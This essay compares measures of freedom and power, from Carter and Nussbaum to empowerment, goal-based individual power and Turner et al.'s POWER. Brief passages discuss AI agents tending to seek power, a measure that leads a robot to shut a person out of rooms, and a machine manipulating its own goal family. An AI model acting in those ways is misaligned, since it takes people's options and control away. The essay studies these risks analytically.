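Ian Carter defended measurement without weights in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) and revisited the argument in an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021). He distinguishes two kinds of value that freedom can have. Freedom to worship has specific value because worship matters to people. Freedom also has non-specific value, which doesn't depend on what any particular option is good for. Money is a rough comparison, since people want some without knowing what they will spend it on. The philosopher Garnett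 reports that the distinction is now standard in philosophy and economics.

Carter argues that if freedom has non-specific value, that value must depend on how much freedom a person has. We can't measure that amount by the value of her particular options, because that would measure their specific value again. A score that rises with the worth of the options would also make talk of overall freedom redundant, as Dworkin believed it was.

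Carter adds that freedom should serve as an independent standard. Someone who defends private property because it increases freedom can't also define freedom as respect for private property, or the defence is circular. In 2010 he put a version of this point to the organisations planning the Human Freedom Index, a ranking of countries. Many of the people there wanted to "just get on with developing the index". Programmers choose default values in much the same way when they want to get on with building a program.

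To avoid weights, Carter measures options by their physical extent. Raising an arm, voting and alarming the cat may all be the same movement, which counts once however many descriptions fit it. He divides space and time into equal units and asks how much movement is open to a person. In Nina and Olga's case, Nina's options have a greater physical extent, because a train covers different ground from a car, whereas two cars can cover the same roads.

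Carter considers which actions a person can combine, and how likely it is that nobody will prevent each combination, rather than just adding up separate actions. Laws affect freedom mostly through these combinations, because a threat of punishment rarely makes the forbidden act itself impossible. Suppose a woman can break or obey a curfew on Monday, and go out or stay in on Tuesday. She has four combinations. If the police always lock up curfew-breakers on Tuesday, she has three, because she can no longer break the curfew and then go out. If they lock them up half the time, the expected number is 3.5.

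Physical extent can also change the result of Taylor's comparison. If each red light lasts 30 seconds, 42 of them take 21 minutes a week, while a religious service might take an hour. Measured in minutes, the ban restricts the believer more than the lights restrict the Londoner. If each light lasted two minutes, the total would be 84 minutes and the Londoner would again be less free. Minutes are only a crude stand-in for Carter's measure, but the example shows a weakness, since it would be strange if the timing of traffic lights determined whether a ban on religion was the greater loss of freedom.

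Carter can answer that the value-free measure doesn't determine which loss is greater overall. A ban on religion takes away something of great specific value, and he says specific and non-specific value both matter. This seems coherent, but it makes the value-free measure much less useful on its own. A government or machine choosing between removing the ban and removing the traffic lights would also need a measure of specific value.

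### Physical extent as a choice

Measuring freedom by physical extent isn't obviously neutral either. A hiker needs kilometres of open country, while a pianist needs a small room and precise control of her fingers. Under a measure based on space, the hiker's options are far more extensive, which the pianist could reasonably dispute.

The economist Robert Sugden pressed this kind of objection in 2003. He agreed with Carter that opportunity is valuable as such, and that measuring it would require a value-neutral way of measuring actions. But he thought every such measure depends on some evaluative perspective, and concluded that nobody can measure opportunity at all. Carter, in the interview with Costella, finds this conclusion puzzling and replies by separating three properties that a concept can have:

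- It is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms.
- It is value-neutral, relative to a given set of ethical positions, if it doesn't imply that one of them is better than the others. This is a matter of degree, because the set can be large or small.
- It is value-independent if one can justify its definition without appealing to ethics.

Carter claims only that his measure is value-free. He accepts that there can be ethical reasons to focus on the physical side of action, and that his measure may need revision if it doesn't fit common-sense comparisons.

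This is a good answer to Sugden, because a measure doesn't have to be value-independent to be usable. But accepting it means conceding that a value-free measure can still depend on values, and this matters for empowerment. The formula for channel capacity is value-free in Carter's sense, because it contains no ethical terms. That remains true when a designer includes only sensors that track capabilities worth preserving, but her reason for choosing those sensors is ethical. The claim that settings carry value judgements is only a claim that the measure isn't value-independent, so pointing out that the formula is value-free doesn't refute it.

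Another objection to Carter concerns variety. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* notes that both sides agree that a more varied set of options offers more freedom, other things being equal. But variety seems to depend on how significantly the options differ, and significance looks like a matter of value. Carter argues that his theory can account for variety without appealing to value. Physical differences do account for the train and the cars, but they aren't always a good guide. Two white pills may be nearly identical in size and shape, and swallowing either takes almost the same movement, though one cures an infection and the other is chalk. Carter could count what the patient is able to do after she recovers, but this only helps when the important difference eventually leads to a difference in movement. Even then, the difference counts in proportion to the movement,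 not to its importance to her.

### Weights and shared attributes

Matthew Kramer, a philosopher of law, takes a middle position in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003). According to the Cambridge Forum for Legal and Political Philosophy's *Professor Matthew Kramer*, he holds that whether someone has a particular freedom is a matter of fact that can be checked without value judgements. He does use value judgements when he adds freedoms up. He measures them mainly by physical extent, then applies multipliers so that important freedoms count for more. If the believer loses 60 minutes and the Londoner 84, any multiplier above 1.4 for worship makes the ban the greater restriction.

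Kramer allows the multipliers to reflect only the values that freedom in general promotes or helps to constitute. Carter doesn't think this helps, because a multiplier for worship still depends on what worship in particular is worth.

Carter (2022), in *Freedom Without Trimmings*, adds a more technical objection. A freedom can be valuable, harmful or neither, but Kramer sorts freedoms only into valuable and not valuable. Carter says this two-way division avoids a paradox but creates conceptual problems of its own. Someone might leave out a separate category for harmful freedoms because, if they had negative weights, taking one away would make a person freer. A government could then claim to liberate people by banning whatever it thought was bad for them.

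Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, handle similarity without weighting each option separately. They were interested in questions such as how to value biodiversity. They give each attribute, such as being a mammal, a weight, and define the diversity of a set as the total weight of all attributes that at least one member has. Each attribute counts once, so a second mammal adds only the weight of the attributes that the set didn't already have.

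A transport example shows how a judgement of similarity affects the theory's scores. Suppose being a train has a weight of 5, being a car has a weight of c, and each colour of car has a weight of 5 − c, so that any vehicle by itself scores 5. Three cars in different colours then score c + 3(5 − c), or 15 − 2c, while a train and one car score 10 whatever the value of c.

| Weight of being a car | Weight of each colour | Three cars | Train and one car |
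|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The ranking reverses when c passes 2.5. In the top row the scores are five times the number of options, so simple counting is one of the possible weightings, the one in which no two options have anything in common. Someone who counts has still made a decision about similarity, which is in effect that a second car is as different from the first as a train is.

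The theory leaves the choice of attributes and weights to whoever uses it. Ammann, for example, applies it to the diversity of people's preferences, where a relevant attribute might be putting a particular alternative first. Because the weights are explicit, a person who disagrees with a ranking can see which weight to dispute.

### Lists of capabilities

The capability approach, which grew out of Amartya Sen's work, assesses what people are actually able to do and be, and it includes value judgments in that assessment. Sen objected to simply counting options because doing so ranks three options that a person considers dreadful the same as three that she considers excellent. But if some capabilities matter more than others, someone has to decide which ones do.

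In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), Nussbaum argues that the capability approach can't provide a theory of justice without a definite list of capabilities. Hers has ten items, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play, and control over one's environment. She thinks freedom in general is a poor goal, because some freedoms are trivial and others harm people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she derives the list from the requirements of human dignity and wants constitutions to guarantee every item to everyone, up to a threshold.

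Nussbaum (2014) also compares the demands of her list with those of a well-written constitution. She says we understand why an item belongs on the list partly by looking at lives that lack it. Sexual violence, for example, shows why the law should protect women's bodily integrity. This gives her a way to argue for items, but it works best for terrible deprivations and helps less in deciding how much play a person needs.

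Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, accepts lists of capabilities but objects to building a "mausoleum" for one that is "fixed and final". A list for assessing poverty may need different capabilities from one for assessing human rights, and people's understanding of society improves over time. He therefore wants people to select and weigh capabilities for each purpose through public discussion. Nussbaum's worry has some force, because a majority could leave out something that a minority badly needs. But Sen's approach also lets people correct a list that leaves them out. Sen and Nussbaum disagree about who should judge which capabilities matter and how firmly to fix that judgement, but both think the judgement is necessary.

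Carter objects to some capability measures for a different reason. A government that wants to equalise people's basic capacities has to assess how well each person reasons or chooses. He thinks it is disrespectful for a state to assess its citizens in this way, and that it should treat everyone above a minimum level of capacity as equals. The objection would also apply to a public service that used a machine to estimate how frightened Elena was. But Elena's options look excellent to someone who can't see her fear, and she might well prefer a machine that detected it.

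### What carries over to channel capacity

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem also applies to empowerment in a world without chance, if we treat each distinguishable outcome as an option. Empowerment is 0 bits with one outcome and 1 bit with two. If two people can bring about k and m outcomes, adding the same new outcome to both sets makes their empowerment log₂(k + 1) and log₂(m + 1), which leaves the ranking unchanged. Empowerment therefore meets all three conditions. Anyone who objects to the tie between Nina and Olga has the same objection to empowerment, unless she groups both cars as one outcome.

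Taylor's objection also applies to empowerment measures. If a driver could freely choose whether to stop at each of 42 junctions, and we counted whole paths, those choices would give her 42 bits, compared with 1 bit for choosing whether to attend one religious service. A machine that maximised this score would therefore remove the traffic lights before it lifted the ban on religious services.

In Nehring and Puppe's terms, a grouping of states gives each group a weight of 1 and all differences inside a group a weight of 0. In a world without chance, empowerment is then the logarithm of the diversity of the outcomes a person can reach. But a grouping has to treat two cars as either the same outcome or fully different ones, so it can't represent a small difference between them, and no grouping is equivalent to the rows with c = 2 and c = 3.

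Noise can make similar outcomes count for less by making it harder to reliably bring about the one you want. Suppose Olga asks for a car by colour and gets the wrong one a tenth of the time. Her two cars now give her a capacity of about 0.53 bits, while Nina, who always gets the train or the red car when she asks for it, has 1 bit. If the car service became perfectly reliable, Olga would have 1 bit too, although the cars would be just as similar.

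Carter treats chance differently. In the curfew example, suppose the woman fixes her plan in advance, and a night in a cell counts as staying in. When the police lock up half the curfew-breakers, Carter's expected number of combinations is 3.5, but the woman's channel capacity is about 1.70 bits, equivalent to 3.25 equally reliable outcomes. The two measures agree when arrest is certain or impossible. In between, capacity is lower because staying in on Tuesday does not reliably show what she chose.

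Capacity ignores how far apart two outcomes are, so it reflects physical extent only if someone builds that into the grouping. It also doesn't preserve Nussbaum's thresholds, because a single number of bits allows more of one thing to make up for the lack of another. A woman with no bodily security could still score highly if she had enough harmless choices elsewhere.

Carter also thinks Pattanaik and Xu's conditions mix up freedom, choice and freedom of choice. His distinction helps to explain why empowerment is 0 bits in every situation with only one possible outcome, since empowerment is closer to a measure of choice than of freedom. A woman who can only lie in bed and a woman who can only walk by the sea both lack a choice, but it is less clear that they are equally free.

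Finally, many philosophers say that only other people can make someone unfree. If a neighbour locks a woman in her house, she is unfree to leave, but if a snowdrift blocks the door, she is merely unable to. One reason to care about the difference, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that respecting people includes not constraining them. Channel capacity is the same in both cases, and would be the same if the machine meant to help her had locked the door.

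## Counting attainable goals instead of states

Sen and Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach, think a measure of what people can do has to start from the things worth being able to do. Their approach inspired Heitzig and Potham to base a person's power on a list of possible goals, called the goal family, instead of on the states she can bring about. A machine can compute her power without knowing which goal she actually has, but it needs the list and a model of how she would behave if she had each goal.

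### From goals to a score

A goal is the set of all states in which a person has what she wanted. For example, the goal "have a job in Leeds" is the set of states in which she has a job there.

1. For each goal g, find C(s,g), the discounted chance that she attains g from her current state s if she tries. If s already satisfies the goal, C is 1. If the world ends without the goal, C is 0. Otherwise it is the average of C over the possible next states s′, multiplied by a discount factor γ:

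   C(s,g) = γ E[C(s′,g)]

2. Raise each C to the power ζ (the Greek letter zeta), and add up the results over the goal family.
3. Take the logarithm:

   I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ

Ignoring discounting, if she can attain any of k goals for certain and has no chance of the rest, the score is log₂ k bits. Plain empowerment gives the same value for k distinguishable outcomes.

The measure still has a time horizon, set by γ. Suppose a woman could take a course that gives her an 80% chance of one job in ten months, or apply for another job that she has a 50% chance of getting next month. At γ = 0.99 a month, the values of C are 0.72 for the first job and 0.50 for the second. At γ = 0.9, they are 0.28 and 0.45, so the second job now adds more to her score.

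### What the axioms settle

In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham chose the exponent and the logarithm by hand and called the choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". In the 2026 version, they derive both from conditions that they think any such score should meet.

| Condition | What it forces, given the conditions above it |
|---|---|
| Only the chances matter, not which goal each belongs to. The score rises smoothly with each chance. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. | The score depends on a sum over goals of some rising function of C |
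| Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score | The function curves upwards |
| Discounting all goals equally never changes a ranking | The function is C^ζ, up to a constant factor, with ζ greater than 1 |
| The scores of two independent parts of life add up | The logarithm |

As an example of the last condition, if a woman can choose freely among three jobs and, separately, between two flats, she has six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 2. The logarithm never changes which of two situations ranks higher for one person, but the exponent can.

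The exponent comes from the second and third conditions. Suppose she has a 60% chance of one goal and a 40% chance of another, and a change shifts these to 70% and 30%. With ζ = 2, the sum rises from 0.52 to 0.58, so the change counts as a gain in power. Economists usually impose the opposite condition on incomes, where moving money from a richer person to a poorer one counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham justify their condition by saying that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. That is plausible, but it reflects a preference for reliability, and someone could consistently prefer a fair chance at two careers to a strong chance at one.

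The axioms settle less about the first step. Six further conditions on C still allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham call taking the simplest a "pragmatic choice". The others can give quite different results. For example, one could average the squares of C over the next states and take the square root. This also meets all six conditions, but it gives a coin toss a value of 0.71 instead of 0.5. With ζ = 2, the coin toss then adds 0.71², or 0.5, to the sum, as much as it would under the simplest formula with ζ = 1. So how much reliability counts depends on the formula for C as well as on ζ.

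Heitzig and Potham call the parameters that remain normative, and they describe what each one favours:

| Parameter | Effect |
|---|---|
| γ_h, the person's discount factor (γ above) | Smaller values favour goals she can attain soon |
| γ_r, the machine's discount factor | Smaller values favour power in the near term |
| ζ | Larger values favour goals she can attain reliably |
| ξ | Larger values give more protection to the people with the least power |
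| η | Larger values favour a steady level of power over time |
| ρ | Larger values favour reducing uncertainty |

Of the normative parameters, only γ_h and ζ affect one person's score at one moment. The others determine how the machine combines scores across people, times and possible futures. The goal family isn't one of these parameters, although it can matter more than any of them.

### How much a sure thing is worth

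Priya is about to move to one of two towns, where she will apply for one job. The first town has six jobs, and she has a 50% chance of getting whichever she applies for. The second has two jobs, and she is certain to get the one she applies for. If the goal family consists of these jobs and we ignore discounting, her individual power is log₂(6 × 0.5^ζ), or 2.58 − ζ bits, in the first town and log₂ 2, or 1 bit, in the second.

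| ζ | Six jobs at 50% | Two certain jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.48 bits | 1 bit |
| 1.5 | 1.08 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | −0.42 bits | 1 bit |

The ranking reverses at ζ = log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Heitzig and Potham also require every state to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps scores from going below zero. Including a goal that Priya has already attained would add 1 to both sums and leave their order unchanged.

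The parameter ζ sets how much certainty counts relative to the number of goals. One certain goal counts as much as 2^ζ goals with a 50% chance, which is 4 of them at ζ = 2 and about 2.1 at ζ = 1.1. A machine could use employment records to estimate how likely Priya is to get each job, but not to choose ζ. If she has rent due and two children, she may well prefer the second town, while someone with savings and a particular ambition might prefer the first. Plain empowerment also weighs certainty against number. It favors the first town, at 1.29 bits against 1 for the second, and has no parameter to change that.

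Heitzig and Potham think ζ = 2 is a natural choice, mainly because of a symmetry argument. Suppose the goals divide all possible outcomes into k groups, so that exactly one goal comes true.

- If the person can bring about whichever goal she likes, she scores log₂ k.
- If the same goal comes true whatever she does, she scores 0.
- If chance picks the goal, with equal probabilities whatever she does, she scores (1 − ζ) log₂ k.

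Heitzig and Potham describe the first case as one where the person is all-powerful and nature is powerless, and the last as the reverse. They suggest that the scores for these two cases should be equally far from zero, which happens only at ζ = 2. With eight goals, the scores for the three cases are then 3, 0 and −3 bits.

This argument depends on treating nature as an opponent whose power counts against the person's. Consider two patients with no say in their treatment. The hospital has already chosen one patient's treatment and will draw the other's at random from eight options. At ζ = 2 the first patient scores 0 bits and the second −3, although they have equally little control. Someone who thinks equal powerlessness should get equal scores would want ζ = 1, where both score 0. Heitzig and Potham's reliability condition rules that value out, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow it. At least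 two appealing symmetries therefore lead to different exponents. The argument also assumes that exactly one goal comes true, but most people's goals overlap, as when Priya can have both a job and a flat.

Their other two arguments for ζ = 2 are about mathematical convenience. Individual power is never lower than a version of channel capacity that penalizes unpredictable results, and at ζ = 2 that version simplifies to the maximum of I(A;S) − H(S|A). The score is also closely related to collision entropy, which is based on the probability that two independent draws give the same result. These are good reasons for a mathematician to start with ζ = 2, but they would be poor reasons for sending Priya to the second town.

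### Splitting a goal

Lucy has a free year, and a machine can get her either a rail pass or a place on a course. The pass would let her spend the year in any one of ten cities but not study, while the course would let her specialise in any one of twenty subjects but not travel. Whichever she gets, she is certain to attain any goal it allows.

| Goal family | Rail pass | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Travel, study | 0 bits | 0 bits |
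| Each of the ten cities, study | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Travel, each of the twenty subjects | 0 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Each city, each subject | 3.32 bits | 4.32 bits |

Lucy, the pass and the course are the same in every row. If travel and study each count as one goal, the pass and the course tie. Splitting travel into ten destinations puts the pass 3.32 bits ahead, while splitting study instead puts the course ahead by even more. The exponent makes no difference here, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

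None of the axioms deals with splitting one goal into several. The condition that only the chances matter, and not which goal each belongs to, gives every goal on the list the same weight. Ten cities therefore count ten times as much as one course of study, although the condition looks even-handed. Goals can also overlap, unlike the groups of states in a partition. A designer could keep the ten cities and add "visit a capital", which would raise the pass's score again without giving Lucy anywhere new to go.

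Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that having to specify a goal family can distort the score, through mistakes or manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader.

Weighting the goals can limit the distortion. For a different purpose, Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum with an average over a prior, which assigns each goal a probability. If study has a weight of a half and each city a weight of a twentieth, the pass and the course both score log₂ 0.5, or −1 bit, so they tie again. The number of cities on the list then doesn't matter, as long as their weights add up to a half and Lucy can reach them all. But someone has to choose the weights, and giving study a third instead of a half would put the pass ahead. Heitzig and Potham intend the prior to come from what the machine learns about the person, which they describe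 as a middle ground between a machine that only empowers people and an assistant that learns their goals.

### Treating every state as a goal

Their own remedy for distorted families is to stop writing them. Every possible state becomes a goal, so the family follows automatically from the machine's model of the world. In worlds where different routes can lead to the same state, each possible continuation of the person's path counts as a goal instead. The computation also becomes simpler, because the machine can work backwards from the end without a separate sum over goals:

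2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ p(s′)^ζ 2^I(s′)

Here p(s′) is her chance of reaching s′ at the next step if she tries, and the 1 stands for her current state, which she has already attained.

This removes the list of goals but makes the score depend on how the model divides the world into states. The ranking of Ann and Ben, which reversed when the grouping changed, reverses again here. Without discounting, each reader's score is log₂(1 + the number of outcomes they can reach). If the model records only the visible page, Ann has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and Ben has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it also records which hands moved, Ann has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and Ben still has 2. Lucy's choice likewise depends on whether the model records which city she is in or only that she is away.

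Counting goals can also bring back the problem with the board of seven useless switches. If the four rooms are the only goals, opening them gives the person 2 bits and connecting the board gives her nothing. But if every continuation of up to three steps is a goal, the board allows 585 continuations, including the current state, and the rooms allow 28. Without discounting, the board gives her 9.19 bits and the rooms give her 4.81, so the robot shuts her out of the rooms again.

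Details that nobody controls cause a different problem, which plain empowerment doesn't have. Suppose a woman can leave a lamp on or off. With every state a goal and ζ = 2, she scores log₂(1 + 2), or 1.58 bits. If the model also records which half of the table a speck of dust randomly drifts to, there are four final states. She has a 50% chance of reaching whichever one she aims for, so her score falls to log₂(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 1 bit. With ten such specks it falls to about 0.003 bits, although she controls the lamp as well as before. Her channel capacity stays at 1 bit throughout. Under this remedy, a detailed enough model of a busy street would make the people who live there look almost powerless.

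Heitzig and Potham considered something similar in 2025, using single final states as goals, and rejected it partly because this family of goals would "not behave well under world model refinements". The specks are an example of such a refinement. However, their experiment with the locked door used every open cell of the grid as a possible goal. This was harmless because the cells were all the same size, but a designer who drew smaller cells behind the door would have made unlocking it look more valuable. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham call for independent testers to attack the whole approach, and mention the model's level of detail and the choice of goals as possible points of failure.

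When actions are unreliable, individual power differs from empowerment even if every outcome counts as a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the two in 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, using ζ = 1. Within groups of fifty situations, the two measures ordered roughly four in five pairs the same way, so replacing states with goals does change the rankings. Both scores still depend on the choice to distinguish five outcomes rather than six.

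### Averaging over what an agent might want

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined another goal-based measure for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether AI agents with very different aims would nonetheless tend to gain control over their surroundings. Their measure, POWER, uses reward functions instead of a list of goals. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is for the agent. To find the POWER of a state s, one computes the best total discounted reward the agent could get from there, V*(s), leaves out the reward for s itself, R(s), and averages over a distribution of reward functions:

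POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The first factor turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers. With k states to choose from, POWER is k/(k + 1).

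In Lucy's case, the rail pass and the course both give 0.5 if travel and study are each a single state. If the ten cities are separate states with independent rewards, the pass gives 10/11, or 0.91, and the course still gives 0.5. But the distribution can undo the split by always giving all ten cities the same reward, which returns the pass to 0.5. If the cities share a reward half the time and have independent rewards the other half, the pass gives 0.70. A distribution can therefore represent two cities as similar but not identical, which no grouping of states can do. This is an advantage, but someone has to decide how similar Rome and Vienna are.

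The distribution determines which goals count, as the goal family does, and Turner and colleagues say that POWER is "sensitive to choice of distribution". One of their distributions puts all the reward on a dead end that the agent can never leave, which gives the dead end the highest possible POWER. By the same reasoning, a woman in a locked cell has maximal POWER if the only thing she might want is to be in it.

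Their answer is that states with more options have at least as much POWER for most distributions. If you shuffle the rewards in any distribution among the states in every possible way, and one state's options contain a copy of another's, at least as many of the shuffled versions give the first state more POWER as give the second more. This is a good answer for unknown agents that might want anything, but it helps less with Lucy, because shuffling gives equal weight to a world where people enjoy Rome and hate being in pain and one where they enjoy pain and hate Rome.

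POWER has no exponent, but it still builds in a choice about how much reliability counts. Suppose Priya is equally likely to want any of the eight jobs in the two towns, and getting the one she wants is worth 1. The average is then 3/8 in the first town and 2/8 in the second, so POWER ranks the six coin tosses higher, as individual power does at ζ = 1. POWER also depends on the horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, Turner and colleagues prove that the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 the difference is at most 0.01, so POWER barely distinguishes the two states for a far-sighted machine.

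### When success counts

Counting goals can detect a failure that no regrouping of states would reveal. One example in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues works like a lift with two buttons. Each button takes the lift to its marked floor 90% of the time, and otherwise the lift gets stuck. If someone swaps the wiring, passengers who keep pressing the marked button never get to the floor they want. Their channel capacity is 0.9 bits before and after the swap, because an observer can infer the button from the floor equally well. With the two floors as goals and ζ = 2, their individual power is 0.70 bits before the swap. Afterwards, their chance of reaching the floor they want is zero for both goals, so their individual power falls to minus infinity.

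This is the strongest reason to prefer goals to states. A machine that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to fix the lift. But the size of the loss depends on assuming that passengers never notice the swap. If the model lets them learn from a few wrong floors, they get most of their power back, so the model's assumptions about human behaviour matter as well as the goals.

A written goal family also makes some value judgements easier to find. A designer of light displays who read the list for the board of switches would see that it has four rooms but no patterns of lights, and could ask for the patterns to count. With plain empowerment, the same judgement might be part of a sensor's design, where she would be less likely to notice it. She could also object to a value of ζ if someone explained it in terms of coin tosses. The designer of the machine still has to decide how finely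 to divide the goals, how much reliability counts and how long people should have to wait.

How visible the list is depends on its source. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive goal families from what large language models represent about generic human goals, so that nobody has to collect data on particular people. Such a family could be far too long for anyone to read, and it would probably make the finest distinctions among the activities people write about most. Lucy's year might then depend on whether the training text distinguished more cities than subjects, and she would have trouble finding the entry to dispute. There is a further risk if the machine can influence its own goal family.

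## Which rankings survive a change of settings

Each reversal so far came from changing one setting while the others stayed fixed. But a machine deciding how to help someone needs a horizon, an action set and a grouping of states all at once, so it matters how the three interact and whether any ranking holds for every choice of settings.

### One decision under six combinations

The numbers in this illustration are invented. An AI can give Grace one of three things:

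- a home system with 64 lighting settings
- a bus pass that takes her to any of 10 places
- a course with 2 outcomes in the first year (she stays on or drops out) and a choice of 12 jobs after five years, or only 3 if she has to apply unaided

We assume that Grace reliably gets whichever outcome she picks, and that the lights and the pass last all five years. Her empowerment from each gift is then the logarithm of the number of outcomes it lets her choose from. If she can freely combine her other choices in life with any of the gifts, those choices add the same number of bits to all three, so we can leave them out.

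The 64 lighting settings are separate outcomes if every physical difference counts, but they are all the same outcome if we group states by Grace's life circumstances, meaning where she spends her time and what work she does.

| Grouping | Horizon and action set | Home system | Bus pass | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every physical difference | One year | 6 bits | 3.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Every physical difference | Five years, with help | 6 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.58 bits |
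| Every physical difference | Five years, without help | 6 bits | 3.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Life circumstances | One year | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Life circumstances | Five years, with help | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.58 bits |
| Life circumstances | Five years, without help | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 1.58 bits |

Each gift comes first in at least one row and last in another, so no two gifts keep the same order throughout. The grouping determines whether the home system comes first or last. The order of the bus pass and the course depends on the horizon and, at five years, on whether Grace has help, but not on the grouping.

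Facts can settle part of the ranking. If Grace certainly won't have help with her applications, the bus pass ranks above the course at both horizons. But the home system can still come anywhere from first to last, depending on how its lighting settings are grouped. An intermediate grouping that distinguishes only bright, dim and dark rooms gives it 1.58 bits, which puts it second at one year. Any grouping that distinguishes at least 13 of the settings puts it first in every row.

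### A ranking that holds for every grouping

A bus pass for ten places should rank at least as high as a pass for eight of the same ten, however we group the places. More generally, if every action in situation B has the same effect as some random mixture of actions in situation A, then A scores at least as high as B under every grouping of states.

The working lamp and the faulty one, which does the opposite of the button one time in ten, meet this condition. The owner of the working lamp can imitate the faulty one by deliberately pressing the wrong button one time in ten. In symbols, each action b in situation B needs a set of probabilities q(a|b) such that, for every state s,

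p_B(s|b) = Σ q(a|b) p_A(s|a)

where the sum runs over the actions a in situation A. The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick any grouping. The chance of ending up in a group is the sum of the chances of the states in it. The mixtures that imitate B's actions state by state therefore also imitate them group by group.
2. Let p(b) be the way of choosing actions that achieves B's capacity under this grouping. A person in situation A can draw b from p(b) and then draw an action a from the mixture that imitates b. The group she ends up in tells an observer exactly as much about b as it would in situation B.
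3. In situation A, b affects the outcome only through a. By the data-processing inequality, the outcome carries at least as much information about a as about b.
4. This way of choosing a therefore gives at least B's capacity. A's capacity is the maximum over all ways of choosing a, so it can't be lower.

"At least as high" allows ties. If a grouping merges "light on" and "light off", both lamps score 0.

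Nasser (2017) studied this condition for communication channels in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* and gave it a geometric form. With three possible outcomes, we can draw a triangle with one corner for each. Each action is a point in the triangle, closer to a corner the more likely it makes that outcome. By mixing her actions, a person in situation A can produce any point in the smallest convex polygon that contains all of A's points. The condition holds exactly when all of B's points lie in that polygon. An action whose effect is a mixture of other actions' effects therefore adds nothing to capacity under any grouping. Two names for one action are a special case.

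Nasser also considered an engineer who has a good decoder, which turns signals back into messages, and wants to know which other lines it will work on. The condition holds exactly when A does at least as well as B for every decoder and every set of message probabilities. This applies to people if we treat the message as what someone wants and the decoder as the rule that matches each outcome to the want it satisfies. When the condition holds, someone who always picks the best action gets what she wants at least as often in A as in B, whatever she is likely to want and however we divide the outcomes among her wants. This is a much stronger reason to prefer A than a higher number of bits.

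### Why most pairs stay unranked

The result covers every grouping, but only at one horizon and for one action set. At a horizon of n steps, each "action" in the proof is a sequence of n actions fixed in advance, and the outcome is the state at step n. Suppose a woman takes out a loan. The condition holds at one month, because she can do everything she could do without the loan, and more. It fails at two years, because the interest has left her unable to pay a deposit that she could otherwise just have afforded.

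Changing the action set can also break the condition. Suppose Grace's course opens twelve jobs if she has help but only three if she doesn't. A shorter course opens five of the twelve, and she could get all five unaided. The longer course then gives her every outcome that the shorter one does only if she has help. The condition holds at every horizon if a gift only adds options and Grace can ignore it without losing anything.

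In a world without chance, the condition requires every state a person can reach in B to be reachable in A. This requirement usually can't be weakened. Suppose B offers at least two states, and one of them, x, is unreachable in A. If x forms one group and all other states form another, B scores 1 bit and A scores 0. The home system, the bus pass and the course offer entirely different outcomes, so no ranking of them could hold for every grouping.

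Such inclusions become rare as the number of possible outcomes grows. Suppose two people can each reach any place in town with probability one half, independently. With ten places, one person can reach everywhere the other can in about 11% of pairs, and with twenty places, in only 0.6%. The real share is probably higher, since someone with a car can get to most places that someone without one can. But a machine that acted only on rankings of this kind would often be unable to rank the options it faced.

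When actions have random outcomes, A can score at least as high as B under every grouping of outcomes even if A can't imitate B. Suppose a hall lamp's "on" button always works and its "off" button fails one time in ten, while a desk lamp's "off" button always works and its "on" button fails four times in ten. The hall lamp has a capacity of 0.76 bits and the desk lamp 0.41, and both have 0 if lit and dark are grouped together. Yet the hall lamp can't imitate the desk lamp, because no mixture of presses on it guarantees darkness. Testing only whether A can imitate B would therefore miss some rankings that hold under every grouping.

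Even the condition depends on someone deciding what counts as the same effect. A pass for ten places and a pass for eight are different pieces of plastic, so strictly speaking a woman carrying one is never in the same physical state as a woman carrying the other. Someone first has to decide to ignore this difference, and the result then holds for every grouping that ignores it.

The result also carries over the assumption that an option never harms a person who could leave it alone. Changing the horizon or grouping would therefore never make the cupboard with the addictive drug rank below an empty one.

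### Where more options can mean a lower score

Like the proof about duplicate actions, this one relies on the maximum in the definition of capacity, so it doesn't apply to measures that assume people act at random. For example, the variance proxy that Du and colleagues used is 25 m² for a woman who can go to the kitchen or to the garden 10 metres from it. If she can also stop halfway between them, it falls to about 16.7 m².

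The algorithm in *When Empowerment Disempowers* shows how much the choice of settings can matter. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants to empower one simulated person in a grid world and measured the effect on a bystander. Their algorithm tries each of a person's actions once, lets everybody move at random for the remaining steps, and then computes how much the person's final position reveals about that first action.

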